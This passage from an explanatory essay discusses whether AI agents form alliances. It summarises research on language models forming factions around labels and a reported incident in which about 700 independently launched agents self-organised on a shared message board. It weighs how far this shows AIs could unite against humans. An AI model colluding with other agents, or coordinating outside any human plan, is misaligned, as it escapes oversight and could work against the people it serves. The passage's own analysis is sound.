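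In the earlier examples, A and B allied because both valued the same product. Del Giudice and colleagues show that language models can form factions without a shared interest like this, and that these factions can make a shared goal harder to reach. AIs might therefore fail to ally with the partners that would benefit them most. The experiment included no humans, so it doesn't show whether AIs would also form factions around the labels "AI" and "human". It also didn't test what happens when loyalty to a label conflicts with an agent's own goal.

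### Joint action that nobody planned

AI agents have also worked together without anyone arranging it. Del Giudice and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on an incident involving about 1,200 independently launched agents. Roughly 700 of them organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and tasks nobody had designed.

The incident suggests that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without a human plan, although about 500 of them didn't join in.

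The incident provides much less evidence about whether AIs with different goals would unite against humans. Agents can divide up work without first settling whose goals will count for more, which is the main problem in a merger. The account of the incident includes no bargain of that kind.
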